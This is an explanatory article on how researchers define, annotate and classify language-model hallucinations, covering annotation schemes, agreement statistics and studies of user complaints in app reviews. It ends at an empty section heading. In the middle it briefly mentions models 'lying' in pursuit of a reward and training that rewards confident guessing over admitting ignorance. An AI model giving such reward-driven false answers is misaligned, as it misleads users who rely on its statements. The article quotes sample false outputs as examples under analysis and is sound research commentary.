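# Classifying Language-Model Hallucinations by Symptom and by Cause

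## What a hallucination is and two ways to classify one

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from very large collections of text and generate new text in reply to a request. Researchers call a model's output a hallucination when it is fluent but false, or unsupported by the source it should follow, and gives no sign of uncertainty. Typical examples are a journal article that does not exist, a wrong date of birth, or a summary that reverses a finding of the original document. Researchers classify these errors either by symptom, meaning the features a reader can see in the answer, or by cause, meaning whatever produced the error in training or use. The two classifications often group errors differently, because errors that look identical can have unrelated causes.

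### How a language model produces an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the text so far it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole text is the product of the single steps:

p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

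Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. No step in this loop checks whether a sentence is true. Token selection usually involves some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its neural network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers set them. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. In post-training, developers refine the resulting "base model" by training it further on chosen examples or by using reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others according to human preferences or automatic checks. Inference is the use of the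 finished model, when the weights stay fixed and a computer runs the model on a user's prompt. Recent "reasoning" systems use extra computation during inference to work through intermediate steps before the final answer.

An error can enter at any of these stages. The training text may contain a falsehood or lack a fact, post-training may reward a confident guess, and at inference the model may randomly sample a word that leads to a false sentence.

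A model's parametric knowledge is the information that training leaves in its weights. A prompt can supply further text, such as a contract that a user pastes in or web pages that a search tool fetches. Anyone can compare an answer with supplied text, but the weights contain no readable list of facts. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that an outsider cannot verify whether a model has a given piece of knowledge. When a model fails to state a fact, training may never have provided it, or the weights may hold it in a form that the prompt doesn't bring out.

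Researchers test parametric knowledge with closed-book question answering, in which the model receives a question but no document or search tool. One common source of questions is TriviaQA, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used to test several models without context in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Another is OpenAI's SimpleQA, which has 4,326 short factual questions, including one that asks in which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut it to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified* after finding wrong labels, repeated questions and uneven topic coverage. As *Thomson* (2026) describes the format, graders mark each response correct, incorrect or not attempted, so abstention (declining to answer or admitting ignorance) counts separately from error.

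A wrong closed-book answer does not show whether the model lacked the fact or failed to produce it. The closed-book test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reduces this uncertainty by asking only for facts that Wikipedia supports, on the assumption that Wikipedia is a significant part of every model's training text. The assumption is reasonable, but it cannot show that a particular model retained a particular fact.

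### What counts as a hallucination

Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, trace the term "hallucination" to computer vision around 2000, where "hallucinating" extra pixels was a useful way to sharpen an image. Researchers in machine translation later applied it to fluent translations unrelated to the original sentence, and researchers in summarisation applied it to passages that the source document does not support, even if they are true. The standard wording for this source-based sense comes from the *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), which defines a hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content".

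A chatbot often has no source to be unfaithful to, and many authors now use "hallucination" to mean output that is false about the world. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the two senses conflict. A prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher who tests general knowledge would call it correct.

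Liu and colleagues propose to settle such cases by requiring evaluators to state their standard of truth. An evaluator specifies a reference world (a document, a database, the state of a game), the part of that world relevant to the input, and a policy for conflicts between sources. Each claim in the answer is then true, false or unknown, and the answer counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false. This definition is clearer, but it does not fully match the older usage. The summarisation literature counts an unverifiable detail added to a summary as a hallucination. Under the unified definition, that detail is an "unknown" claim and therefore not a hallucination, unless the evaluator treats anything absent from the source as false.

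Confidence is the other point of dispute. Kim and colleagues reserve the word for wrong answers that express no doubt. Current models are fluent nearly all the time, they argue, so fluency no longer separates anything, and a flat falsehood is the more dangerous error because it gives the reader no cue to check. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations more loosely as "plausible but false statements". The choice changes what an evaluation counts:

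| Output | Unfaithful to a source | False about the world | Confidently false |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary adds a true fact that the article lacks | counts | does not count | does not count |
| The Holmes reply above | counts | does not count | does not count |
| A wrong birthday, stated flatly, with no source in the prompt | does not apply | counts | counts |
| The same birthday after "I am not sure, but maybe" | does not apply | usually counts | does not count |

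Maleki and colleagues collected 333 definitions of hallucination from papers published up to October 2023 and found no consistent usage. A later audit by Kim and colleagues confirms that the disagreement has continued.

### Confabulation and fabrication

Some authors would drop the word "hallucination". In psychiatry it means a sensory experience without an external stimulus, and Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that language models have no sensory experiences. They prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for producing false details without recognising them as false or intending to deceive. Maleki and colleagues relay another objection from psychiatry, that the metaphor stigmatises people with schizophrenia by associating their illness with a machine's faults.

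In *ChatGPT*, an editorial in a schizophrenia journal, Emsley (2023) argues for "fabrication" and "falsification", terms from research misconduct, after the chatbot supplied references that did not exist and misreported the content of papers that did. The US standards agency NIST instead adopts "confabulation" in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), which records complaints that both "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to machines. "Confabulation", a diagnosis from neurology, seems open to the same complaint. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (2026) describes human and machine confabulation as similar in observable behaviour but treats the underlying mechanisms as fundamentally different.

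"Confabulation" has also acquired incompatible meanings. Farquhar and colleagues use it for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model given identical instructions sometimes names the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes an incorrect one. Kim and colleagues use the word for answers that stay wrong however the question is asked. They would call the sotorasib error a "semantic illusion", a confident error that some equivalent rephrasing or resampling corrects. The word is therefore ambiguous unless the writer says whose definition applies.

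### Symptoms, mechanisms and behavioural tests

A symptom-based classification sorts errors by features visible in the output alone or in a comparison of the output with a source. Alansari and Luqman (2025) give examples of the usual types in *Large Language Models Hallucination*. Naming Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia contradicts a known fact, and crediting a Sarah Collins with the first journey to Mars fabricates a fact. Answering a request for an Arabic translation of a passage on plastic pollution with an English remark about plastic in the ocean violates an instruction. Annotators can apply these labels without knowing anything about the model. But, as Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) observe in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, each category describes only a relation between the output and a reference.

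A mechanism-based classification sorts errors by what produced them in training or inference. Alansari and Luqman look for causes in six stages of development, from data collection to inference. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) uses three categories (data, training and inference) but acknowledges that they overlap, since gaps in the data can combine with unstable sampling to produce a single error. Some works, including Cossio's *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), list both visible types and causes, but listing both does not show which cause produces which type. Farquhar and colleagues note that a similar "symptom" can come from arbitrary guessing, misconceptions in the training data, "lying" in pursuit of a reward, or a systematic failure of reasoning.

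Behavioural tests are a middle option. The tester rewords the question, alters the instructions or samples again, and infers a likely cause from how the answers change. This requires no access to the weights or training data, but the cause is still inferred from outputs, and the result depends on which variations the tester tries.

### One question, three wrong answers

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report asking three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" on 11 November 2025. GPT-5 answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and described it as a fund traded on the New York Stock Exchange. All three answers are wrong. The intended answer is presumably "Production Guild of Great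 Britain", which a diagram in the paper shows among the possible outputs.

A reader can diagnose a fair amount from the text alone. The question came with no document, so the errors concern factuality (agreement with the world) rather than faithfulness to a supplied text. They look like inventions, although an annotator who starts from the correct expansion could equally call them contradictions of a known fact. Two faults in Claude's answer are visible without looking anything up. The initials of its expansion do not spell PGGB, and it describes a "privately held" fund on a public exchange, which is odd. GPT-5's answer began by saying that the letters can mean different things in different contexts, but it expressed no doubt about the expansion it gave, so it still looks confidently false in Kim and colleagues' sense.

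We can't tell from the text why any of this happened. The three different answers came from three different models, and the paper shows only one answer from each. We therefore don't know whether any one model would repeat its answer, so the differences aren't evidence of random guessing.

Asking one chatbot again would address that. The 2025 preprint by the same group, *Why language models hallucinate*, reports such a case: an open-source model, asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different dates, all wrong. Suppose someone put the PGGB question to one of the chatbots twenty times in varied wording. The same wrong expansion every time would point to a stable association, perhaps an error learned from the training text. A new invention each time would suggest that nothing in the weights favours one answer under those prompts. If "Production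 Guild of Great Britain" appeared even once, the information would almost certainly be in the weights, since nobody hits on that phrase by luck. (A correct birthday is weaker evidence, because a random guess succeeds about once in 365 tries.)

Even twenty wrong answers would not show whether the fact was missing from the training text or stored in the model but not retrievable. The first step in finding out is to search the training text for the guild's name next to its initials. If the pair never occurs, the fact was probably missing. If it occurs hundreds of times, a missing fact doesn't explain the error, and the next step is to look inside the network for signs that it represents the correct name while outputting another. Comparing the model before and after post-training could show whether post-training led it to guess rather than decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues have a general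 theory that training and scoring reward guesses, but they did not trace these three answers to a cause. The sentence about web search in their methods is also unclear, which leaves some doubt whether all three chatbots answered from parametric knowledge alone.

### What to check and what to repair

For a reader, classifying a hallucination by symptom is the useful approach, because the symptom determines how to check for the error. Emsley asked ChatGPT for literature on the thalamus and received five references. Searches by author, title and journal failed to find three of them, and the identifier numbers led to unrelated publications. A search like this exposes an invented reference within minutes, but if the chatbot has misreported the findings of a real paper, the reader has to open the paper. The reader does not need to know how the error arose in either case.

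A developer needs to know the cause of an error to choose a fix. Kim and colleagues expect a change of prompt or sampling method to correct many errors when the model can already produce the right answer under another wording. They expect errors from missing or unreachable knowledge to require outside information or retraining. If the PGGB error came from a gap in the training text, a search tool or new data could fill it. But if it came from post-training that rewarded any answer over "I don't know", the model would still invent an answer for the next unfamiliar abbreviation, even if the developer added data on every guild in Britain.

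## Comparing the answer with a source or with the facts

Symptom-based classifications come from annotation. People compare a model's answers with a source they trust, such as an encyclopedia or the article the model was summarising, and label each passage that does not match. Since 2020 researchers have published many sets of labels, and some labels have changed meaning from one set to the next.

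### From an answer to a label

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so annotators first divide it. Some mark spans, which are stretches of text. Others break the answer into atomic facts, which are single statements to check one at a time.

In *HalluTruthQA-4K*, Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) marked the hallucinated spans in a model's answers to 4,000 Arabic questions. One question asks which surah (chapter) of the Qur'an has two places for prostration. The model correctly named al-Hajj but gave the verses as 18 and 29 instead of 18 and 77, and the annotators marked only "29". Each span had to be "minimal but complete", with enough text to identify the error and no unrelated correct text. An answer with a correct main point and a false supporting quotation still counted as hallucinated, but the annotators marked only the quotation. They marked the whole answer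 if it was unintelligible or off topic.

Atomic facts are easier to count, but splitting a sentence into them can lose information. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the splitting with a sentence that describes the flag of the Japanese Empress as square, with a white background and a chrysanthemum design smaller than another flag's. It derives three claims: the flag has a chrysanthemum, it has a white background, and it is square. The size comparison is missing, so a checker working from the list would never test it.

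The annotators then compare each piece with a reference and label the result. Most schemes have separate labels for text that the reference contradicts and text that it neither supports nor contradicts.

### The schemes of 2020 to 2023

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, gave trained annotators 500 BBC news articles, each with five one-sentence summaries, four from different neural networks and one by the BBC's journalist. Three annotators compared each summary with its article, marked the spans that the article did not support, and labelled each span intrinsic or extrinsic. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the document. For example, one article reported that Zac Goldsmith had been selected as a candidate for mayor of London and named Sadiq Khan as a likely rival, but one system wrote "Former London mayor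 Sadiq Khan". An extrinsic hallucination adds material that the document lacks, as when another system called the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith".

The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* extended the intrinsic/extrinsic distinction to translation, dialogue and other tasks, but defined it differently. Output is intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. If the source says the US approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary that gives the year as 2021 is intrinsic. A summary that adds Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the source does not mention, is extrinsic. This definition changes how some cases are classified. In Maynez and colleagues' scheme, "former London mayor" is intrinsic because it recombines the Goldsmith article's own terms. But they note only that the article does not confirm Khan as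 a former mayor, so the phrase looks extrinsic under the survey's definition.

Neither version suits a chatbot that answers without a document. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues proposed three types based on what the output conflicts with, as summarised in *Drowzee* (2024). Input-conflicting output departs from the user's request or material, context-conflicting output contradicts what the model wrote earlier, and fact-conflicting output contradicts world knowledge. *Hallucination-aware Optimization for Large Language Model-empowered Communications* (2024) gives the example of a user who asks how many times the letter "t" occurs in "Artificial Intelligence". A reply about the branches of AI research is input-conflicting, and a wrong count is fact-conflicting. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) instead uses "context-conflicting" for output that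 contradicts information the user supplied.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, divided the field into factuality and faithfulness, and several later schemes build on their version, which first appeared in 2023. These are its subtypes, with their examples:

| Main type | Subtype | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Contradiction, wrong entity | Thomas Edison developed the first practical telephone |
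| Factuality | Contradiction, wrong relation | Edison invented the light bulb (he improved earlier designs) |
| Factuality | Fabrication, unverifiable | Building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger" |
| Factuality | Fabrication, overclaim | The tower is widely recognised as the start of green architecture |
| Faithfulness | Instruction inconsistency | Asked to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish, the model answers the question |
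| Faithfulness | Context inconsistency | The supplied text puts the Nile's source in the Great Lakes region, and the summary puts it in mountain ranges |
| Faithfulness | Logical inconsistency | A solution reaches 2x = 8 and concludes that x = 3 |

In the translation example, as in the Sherlock Holmes case, the model's reply is true but unfaithful.

### True statements that the source lacks

An extrinsic statement can also be true, and Maynez and colleagues measured how often this happens. In a second round of annotation, annotators who could consult Wikipedia and Google judged whether each of 1,869 machine-written summaries with at least one marked span was true as a whole. They found that most were not. The best system, a pretrained model, produced extrinsic material in 64.1% of its summaries, and annotators judged only about a tenth of those summaries true. The lowest share judged true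 for any system was about one in thirty.

Under the same marking rules, 76.9% of the journalists' own summaries contained a hallucination, compared with 73.1% to 79.3% for the four systems. The BBC summaries in this dataset are the introductory sentences of the articles, and journalists often put facts there that don't appear in the rest of the text. Maynez and colleagues presumed these sentences to be true and left them out of the second round. Summaries can therefore have a high rate of hallucination in this sense and still be accurate.

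Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, looked at single names, dates and numbers instead of whole sentences. They labelled the 2,838 entities in 800 summaries of BBC articles by a system called BART. The article supported 1,921 of these entities, and another 55 used something in the article incorrectly. Of the 862 that were absent from the article, slightly more than half (441) were true, and the other 421 were either false or impossible to confirm online.

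Cao and colleagues argue that such additions can help a reader, for example by explaining who a politician is. Maynez and colleagues also accept additions that are true and improve the summary. But a reader cannot verify an addition from the source, and the *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* treats this as a risk in itself. The survey reports very low tolerance for additions in summaries and in text generated from data tables, and more tolerance in open conversation, where replies should also be engaging. Both positions seem right for their own settings. A summary of a patient's notes, for example, should not add anything missing from the notes, even if it is true of most patients.

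### The training data as the reference

Bang and colleagues kept the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but redefined them in HalluLens. An extrinsic hallucination is output inconsistent with the model's training data. An intrinsic hallucination is output that contradicts the input or that the input does not support. An unsupported addition to a summary, the standard example of an extrinsic hallucination since 2020, is therefore intrinsic under the new definitions.

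Bang and colleagues wanted to separate hallucination from factuality. Testing factuality requires an outside authority on what is true, and people may dispute that authority. Hallucination, in their view, concerns only whether the model stays consistent with what it had access to. They criticise both Zhang's and Huang's schemes for mixing the two, and illustrate the difference with questions about the Olympics. If a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked in December 2024 for the latest Summer Olympics and answers "Tokyo", the answer is out of date but agrees with the training data, so they do not count it as a hallucination. If a user instead supplies a document placing the 2024 games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is true but counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

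Bang and colleagues do not count a statement as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. Many readers will find this strange, because a model that repeats a popular error from its training text, such as the claim that Edison invented the light bulb, would not be hallucinating.

The definition is also hard to apply, because outsiders can rarely search a model's training data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, on the same assumption as the FACTS test. They also ask about invented things, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, to test the model on what its training data cannot contain. Wikipedia is an imperfect substitute, because a wrong answer that matches an error on some other website counts against the model in the test, although by the definition it is not a hallucination. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence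 in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) word the definition more cautiously, referring to knowledge that the model "is expected to have encountered" in pretraining.

### Finer categories in 2025 and 2026

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, expanded Huang's scheme into eleven categories. Except for the Nile summary, the examples are theirs:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Task type inconsistency | Asked to add up a list of numbers, the model removes duplicates |
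| Task requirement inconsistency | Asked for a high-level category, it gives "Market Trends/Stock Market Performance" |
| Contradiction with input content | The Nile summary above |
| Baseless information | While correcting the spelling of a sentence about a barking dog, it adds a squirrel |
| Information omission | The corrected sentence leaves out what the dog barked at |
| Contradiction within output content | A recipe for a White Grapefruit Mule ends as a Red Grapefruit Mule |
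| Structural incoherence | A list of ingredients repeats "1/4 cup milk" |
| Factual recall error | Asked where Messi plays now, it answers Barcelona |
| Factual inference error | An explanation has computers colouring older cartoons |
| Fabricated entity | A "Sapphire Lattice" of underwater crystals turns tropical seas turquoise |
| Fictional attribution | Tsar Nicholas II negotiates secretly with Britain over a new monarchy |

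Written criteria separate the categories that annotators might confuse. A recall error concerns one atomic fact, while an inference error involves several. A fabricated entity does not exist, whereas a fictional attribution attaches an invented claim to a real person or thing. The scheme is also wider than most definitions of hallucination, because it includes problems such as a shortened sentence or a repeated ingredient, which need not contain anything false.

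Xu and colleagues manufactured the errors, so their data can't be used to estimate how often each category occurs naturally. They gave GPT-4o a correct output, a definition and three examples, and told it to introduce an error of the required kind. Each altered output contains one erroneous span, but real answers can contain more than one, as did 22.1% of the hallucinated answers in HalluTruthQA-4K.

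The errors in HalluTruthQA-4K arose without such prompting, in answers from an Arabic-centred model called Fanar-1-9B-Instruct. The questions cover Islamic knowledge, history, science and geography, with 1,000 in each field. Annotators found errors in 1,789 of the 4,000 answers and marked 2,419 spans. Bekhouche and colleagues sort these errors into five broad and 22 fine types and report shares for the broad ones:

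| Broad type | Fine types include | Share of spans |
|---|---|---|
| Factual contradiction | wrong entity, date, number, place or cause | 58.9% |
| Context inconsistency | unsupported claim, wrong citation, over-specific addition | 27.4% |
| Factual fabrication | invented entity, source, event or explanation | 11.1% |
| Nonsensical or irrelevant response | off-topic or unintelligible text | 1.5% |
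| Logical inconsistency | invalid inference, self-contradiction, false negation | 1.1% |

The mix of types depends heavily on the field. Factual contradictions make up 92.6% of the spans in science. In Islamic knowledge, where many questions depend on identifying the correct verse or authority, the largest type is context inconsistency, at 60.9%. Fabrication reaches 28.7% in geography. A different selection of questions would have changed the overall shares, and a different model might have too.

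"Context inconsistency" also has a new meaning here. Huang and colleagues use "context" to mean text supplied by the user. Fanar answered from memory, and Bekhouche and colleagues compare its claims with evidence that their experts had verified but that the model was never given.

### One sentence under five schemes

An example from Cao and colleagues shows how these definitions interact. A news article on asylum policy quotes "Mr Juncker" addressing the European Parliament. The machine-written summary begins with "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". Neither his office nor his first name appears in the article, but both are correct. The table applies each scheme's definitions to the words "European Commission President".

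| Scheme | Reference | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | the article, then world knowledge | extrinsic, but factual |
| Huang and colleagues, factuality | world knowledge | no error |
| Bang and colleagues, intrinsic | the article | hallucination |
| Bang and colleagues, extrinsic | the training data | almost certainly no hallucination |
| Xu and colleagues | the article, because the task is a summary | baseless information |

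RAGTruth, a collection of human-annotated answers based on supplied text, would also count the phrase as hallucinated. Agnimo and colleagues point out that its criterion can label a correct statement as hallucinated if the supplied text does not support it. The article's date also matters, because Juncker left office in 2019 and a checker who used today's facts would call his title out of date.

There would be no dispute if the summary had instead misstated the number of additional asylum seekers, which the article gives as 120,000. A figure of 12,000 would be a contradiction under every scheme that compares the summary with the article, whatever name the scheme used. The schemes differ mainly over statements that the reference neither confirms nor rules out.

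### How far annotators agree

Two annotators can agree by luck, especially when there are few labels. Researchers therefore usually report kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often they use each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. About 45% of answers in HalluTruthQA-4K are hallucinated, so two people labelling at random at that rate would agree about half the time. The reported kappa of 0.92 therefore corresponds to agreement on roughly 96% of answers.

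| Work | What the annotators judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | supported, intrinsic or extrinsic, word by word | κ = 0.67 to 0.73 |
| Maynez and colleagues | whether the summary is true | κ = 0.88 to 0.91 |
| Cao and colleagues | one of four labels for each entity | κ = 0.81 |
| Xu and colleagues | whether a planted error fits its category | 80.6% raw agreement |
| Bekhouche and colleagues | whether the answer contains an error | κ = 0.92 |
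| Bekhouche and colleagues | which of five broad types | κ = 0.86 |
| Bekhouche and colleagues | which of 22 fine types | κ = 0.80 |

Annotators agree less as the labels become finer. According to Bekhouche and colleagues, the hardest categories to tell apart are unsupported claims, citation mismatches, wrong attributions and over-specific additions. This is not surprising, since all four concern the link between a claim and its evidence. Their agreement figures may also be somewhat too high, because one expert labelled each field and the second readers reviewed those records instead of starting from blank ones, which makes agreement easier.

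The 80.6% agreement in HAD isn't comparable with a kappa of 0.80. A planted error entered the test set unchanged only if both annotators accepted it, and about two-thirds of the errors passed. A rough calculation from these two figures gives a kappa near 0.5. Even people who knew which category GPT-4o had aimed for often disagreed on whether it had succeeded. Xu and colleagues' trained classifier had related difficulties, confusing recall errors with inference errors, and contradictions of the input with contradictions within the output.

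Incoherent text is also hard to check for faithfulness. In a pilot for *FEQA* (2020), annotators often could not agree whether a sentence such as "Chelsea beat Chelsea 5-3" was faithful to its source. The solution was to have annotators judge first whether the sentence made sense, and only then whether it was faithful.

### Why the frequencies cannot be pooled

The published figures can't be combined to show what share of all hallucinations are inventions, contradictions, or true additions. Maynez and Cao used the same BBC dataset and asked nearly the same question, how much of the unsupported material is true. Maynez found that a tenth or less was true, while Cao found about half. Differences between the systems may explain part of the gap, but the counting rules also differ. Maynez counted a summary as true only if all three annotators judged the whole sentence true, so a single false word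 was enough to fail it. Cao and colleagues labeled each entity separately, so a correct title could count as true even if the same summary gave a false date.

The unit matters even when everyone agrees on what an error is. Suppose that each atomic fact in an answer has a probability q of being wrong, independently of the others. The probability that an answer with n facts contains at least one error is then

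1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 5%, an answer with three facts has a 14% chance of containing an error, and one with twenty facts has a 64% chance. The same model therefore looks fairly reliable if the evaluator counts wrong facts, but very unreliable if the evaluator counts long answers that contain an error. Actual data follow the formula only loosely. In HalluTruthQA-4K, 20.2% of answers of up to five words contain errors, compared with 59.3% of those with 16 to 30 words, but the rate does not keep rising in longer answers.

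Broad rankings face the same difficulty. *AraHalluEval* (2025) reports that factual errors outnumber faithfulness errors for every model and task it tested, in Arabic question answering and summarisation. The large share of factual contradictions in HalluTruthQA-4K doesn't confirm this ranking, because its questions came without a source text for the model to misreport. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, coded the hallucination studies they reviewed into five recurring types but declined to give their frequencies, because the studies used incompatible definitions, prompts and domains. That seems the right decision. A percentage from one of these studies describes its own models, questions and rules, and it can support a comparison between two models that the same annotators judged in the same way.

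### Causes hidden in the labels

Annotation is dependable within a single study because trained annotators who share a reference and written rules mostly agree on the labels. They can annotate any system whose output they can read. They cannot observe what caused an error, although several annotation schemes include a guess about the cause.

Maynez and colleagues suspected that intrinsic errors come from a poor internal representation of the document, and that extrinsic errors come from a system falling back on general patterns of language. But the label alone can't establish the cause. In their data, the journalists' summaries contained extrinsic material more often than any system's did, probably because the journalists knew the story.

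Xu and colleagues define a factual recall error partly by its cause, which they give as "the model's inability to accurately recall or access relevant knowledge". Their example is the answer that Messi plays for Barcelona. Messi left the club in 2021, so a model could give that answer by accurately recalling older training text. The stated cause also doesn't apply to the errors in their own dataset, because GPT-4o wrote them on request and not through a failure of recall.

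Huang and colleagues list types and causes of hallucination separately, and the claim that Edison invented the light bulb appears in both lists. They classify it as a wrong relation in the list of types and as a falsehood copied from the training data in the list of causes. For the second classification, they simply assume that the training data repeat the claim. An annotator who has only the sentence and an encyclopedia can confirm that Edison did not invent the light bulb, but cannot identify the source of the model's error.

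## What users report and what they fail to notice

Annotators are asked to look for errors and have a reference to check against. Ordinary users want a recipe, a summary or a travel plan, and they report an error only if they notice it and care enough to complain. Some researchers have collected these complaints from app stores and discussion forums, while others have run experiments on the errors that people accept as true.

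### Seven kinds of complaint in app reviews

Massenon, Gambo and colleagues (2025), in *My AI is Lying to Me*, collected about three million reviews of 90 mobile apps with AI features, dating from January 2022 to December 2024. The apps included chatbots, image generators, assistants and educational tools. The researchers narrowed the reviews down in stages:

| Stage | Reviews left |
|---|---|
| All reviews collected | about 3,000,000 |
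| Mentions the AI, with words such as "bot", "answer" or "generated" | about 350,000 |
| Also contains a phrase that suggests a hallucination, such as "wrong info", "made up" or "gibberish" | about 20,000 |
| Selected for reading | 1,000 |
| Clearly reports a hallucination | 350 |

Two researchers read the 1,000 reviews, with good agreement (κ = 0.78). They then sorted the 350 confirmed reports into seven types, which they developed from the reviews and from earlier research:

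| Type | Example | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Factual incorrectness | A travel guide names Paris as the capital of England | 38% |
| Nonsensical or irrelevant output | Asked for a science-fiction plot, a story generator lists farm animals | 25% |
| Fabricated information | A recipe app invents a spice called "solar-salt" | 15% |
| Logical inconsistency | An event is on Saturday, and later on Tuesday | part of the remaining 22% |
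| Persona deviation | A professional assistant suddenly uses slang and emojis | part of the remaining 22% |
| Visual fabrication | An avatar has three hands and a floating hat | part of the remaining 22% |
| Repetitive output | A chatbot types "hello" endlessly | part of the remaining 22% |

The boundaries between similar types are loose, and Massenon and colleagues accept that their types may overlap. In the paper's sample annotations, a picture of a five-legged dog counts as fabricated information, although visual fabrication has its own type. A "poem" consisting of the word "cat" ten times counts as nonsense rather than repetition.

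### What the 1.75% is a share of

Massenon and colleagues estimate the prevalence of hallucination reports at 1.75% by dividing the 350 confirmed reports by the 20,000 reviews that passed both keyword filters. But they read only 1,000 of those reviews, so the calculation counts the other 19,000 as reporting no hallucinations. Among the reviews they read, 35% reported one.

The number of reports among the 20,000 reviews depends on how the researchers chose the 1,000 they read, which they describe in two ways. If they sampled randomly from each app category, the 35% would apply to the whole set, which would contain about 7,000 reports. If they ranked the reviews by a "relevance score" and took the top 1,000, the unread reviews would probably contain proportionally fewer reports, and the total would be between 350 and 7,000. Their figure for the precision of the selection doesn't help, because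 they give it as 0.65 when 350 out of 1,000 is 0.35.

None of these figures is a hallucination rate, because a single review may cover months of use and nobody counted how many answers the reviewers received or how many were wrong.

### How the selection shaped the types

The relevance score favoured angry reviews. A review gained points if a sentence combined a word about AI with a word about falsehood or nonsense, if its overall topic matched such complaints, and if its tone was strongly negative. Reviews that matched on words or topic also got a large bonus if they gave only one or two stars. A four-star review from a satisfied user who mentioned a wrong date was therefore unlikely to reach the top 1,000.

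This makes some of the results partly circular. Reviews with a confirmed hallucination averaged 1.8 stars, compared with 3.5 for reviews that mentioned the AI without reporting one. Massenon and colleagues conclude that users treat a "lying" AI as a severe product defect. That may well be true, but a selection method that favors low ratings would produce a gap anyway. They also list "made up" and "no sense" among the phrases typical of hallucination reports, but they had used similar phrases to find those reports.

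The keyword list also affected how often each type appeared. It has entries for factual errors, nonsense, fabrication, contradiction and general distrust, but none for loops, changes of persona or malformed images. A review about a three-handed avatar could pass the filter only if it also contained one of the listed phrases. The unlisted types may therefore make up a larger share of all complaints than of the filtered reviews. But the list doesn't explain the whole ranking, because contradictions had their own entries and still ranked below fabrication.

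### What users call a hallucination

Most research definitions would exclude three of the seven types. A chatbot that repeats "hello" makes no claim that could be false, and an assistant that switches to slang may still give correct information. A malformed avatar is an image, and a fantasy figure with three hands doesn't misstate any fact. Users group these together because in each case the app did something strange that they hadn't asked for.

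Users also seem to give more weight to nonsense than annotators do. Nonsensical and irrelevant output makes up a quarter of the app complaints, but only 1.5% of the error spans that Bekhouche and colleagues marked in Fanar's Arabic answers. The two studies cover different systems and tasks, so the size of the gap isn't reliable, but its direction is to be expected, because anyone can see that a list of farm animals is not a plot, whereas spotting a wrong date takes knowledge or a search. Nonsense is also memorable. In *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, Di Lodovico (2025) connects reactions to nonsensical ChatGPT output with uncanniness and fear of AI.

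Complaints about a type of error depend on how often the error occurs (e), how likely users are to notice it (d) and how likely they are to report it once they have noticed (r). The share of all complaints that concern type i is then

eᵢdᵢrᵢ / (e₁d₁r₁ + e₂d₂r₂ + …)

Suppose that wrong dates are ten times as common as loops, and that users notice every loop but only one wrong date in twenty. If they are equally likely to complain about either error once they notice it, loops would account for two-thirds of the complaints about the two. To estimate real frequencies from complaints, a researcher would need to know how often users notice each type of error and how often they report the ones they notice. App reviews don't provide either rate.

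### Complaints about seven chatbots on Reddit

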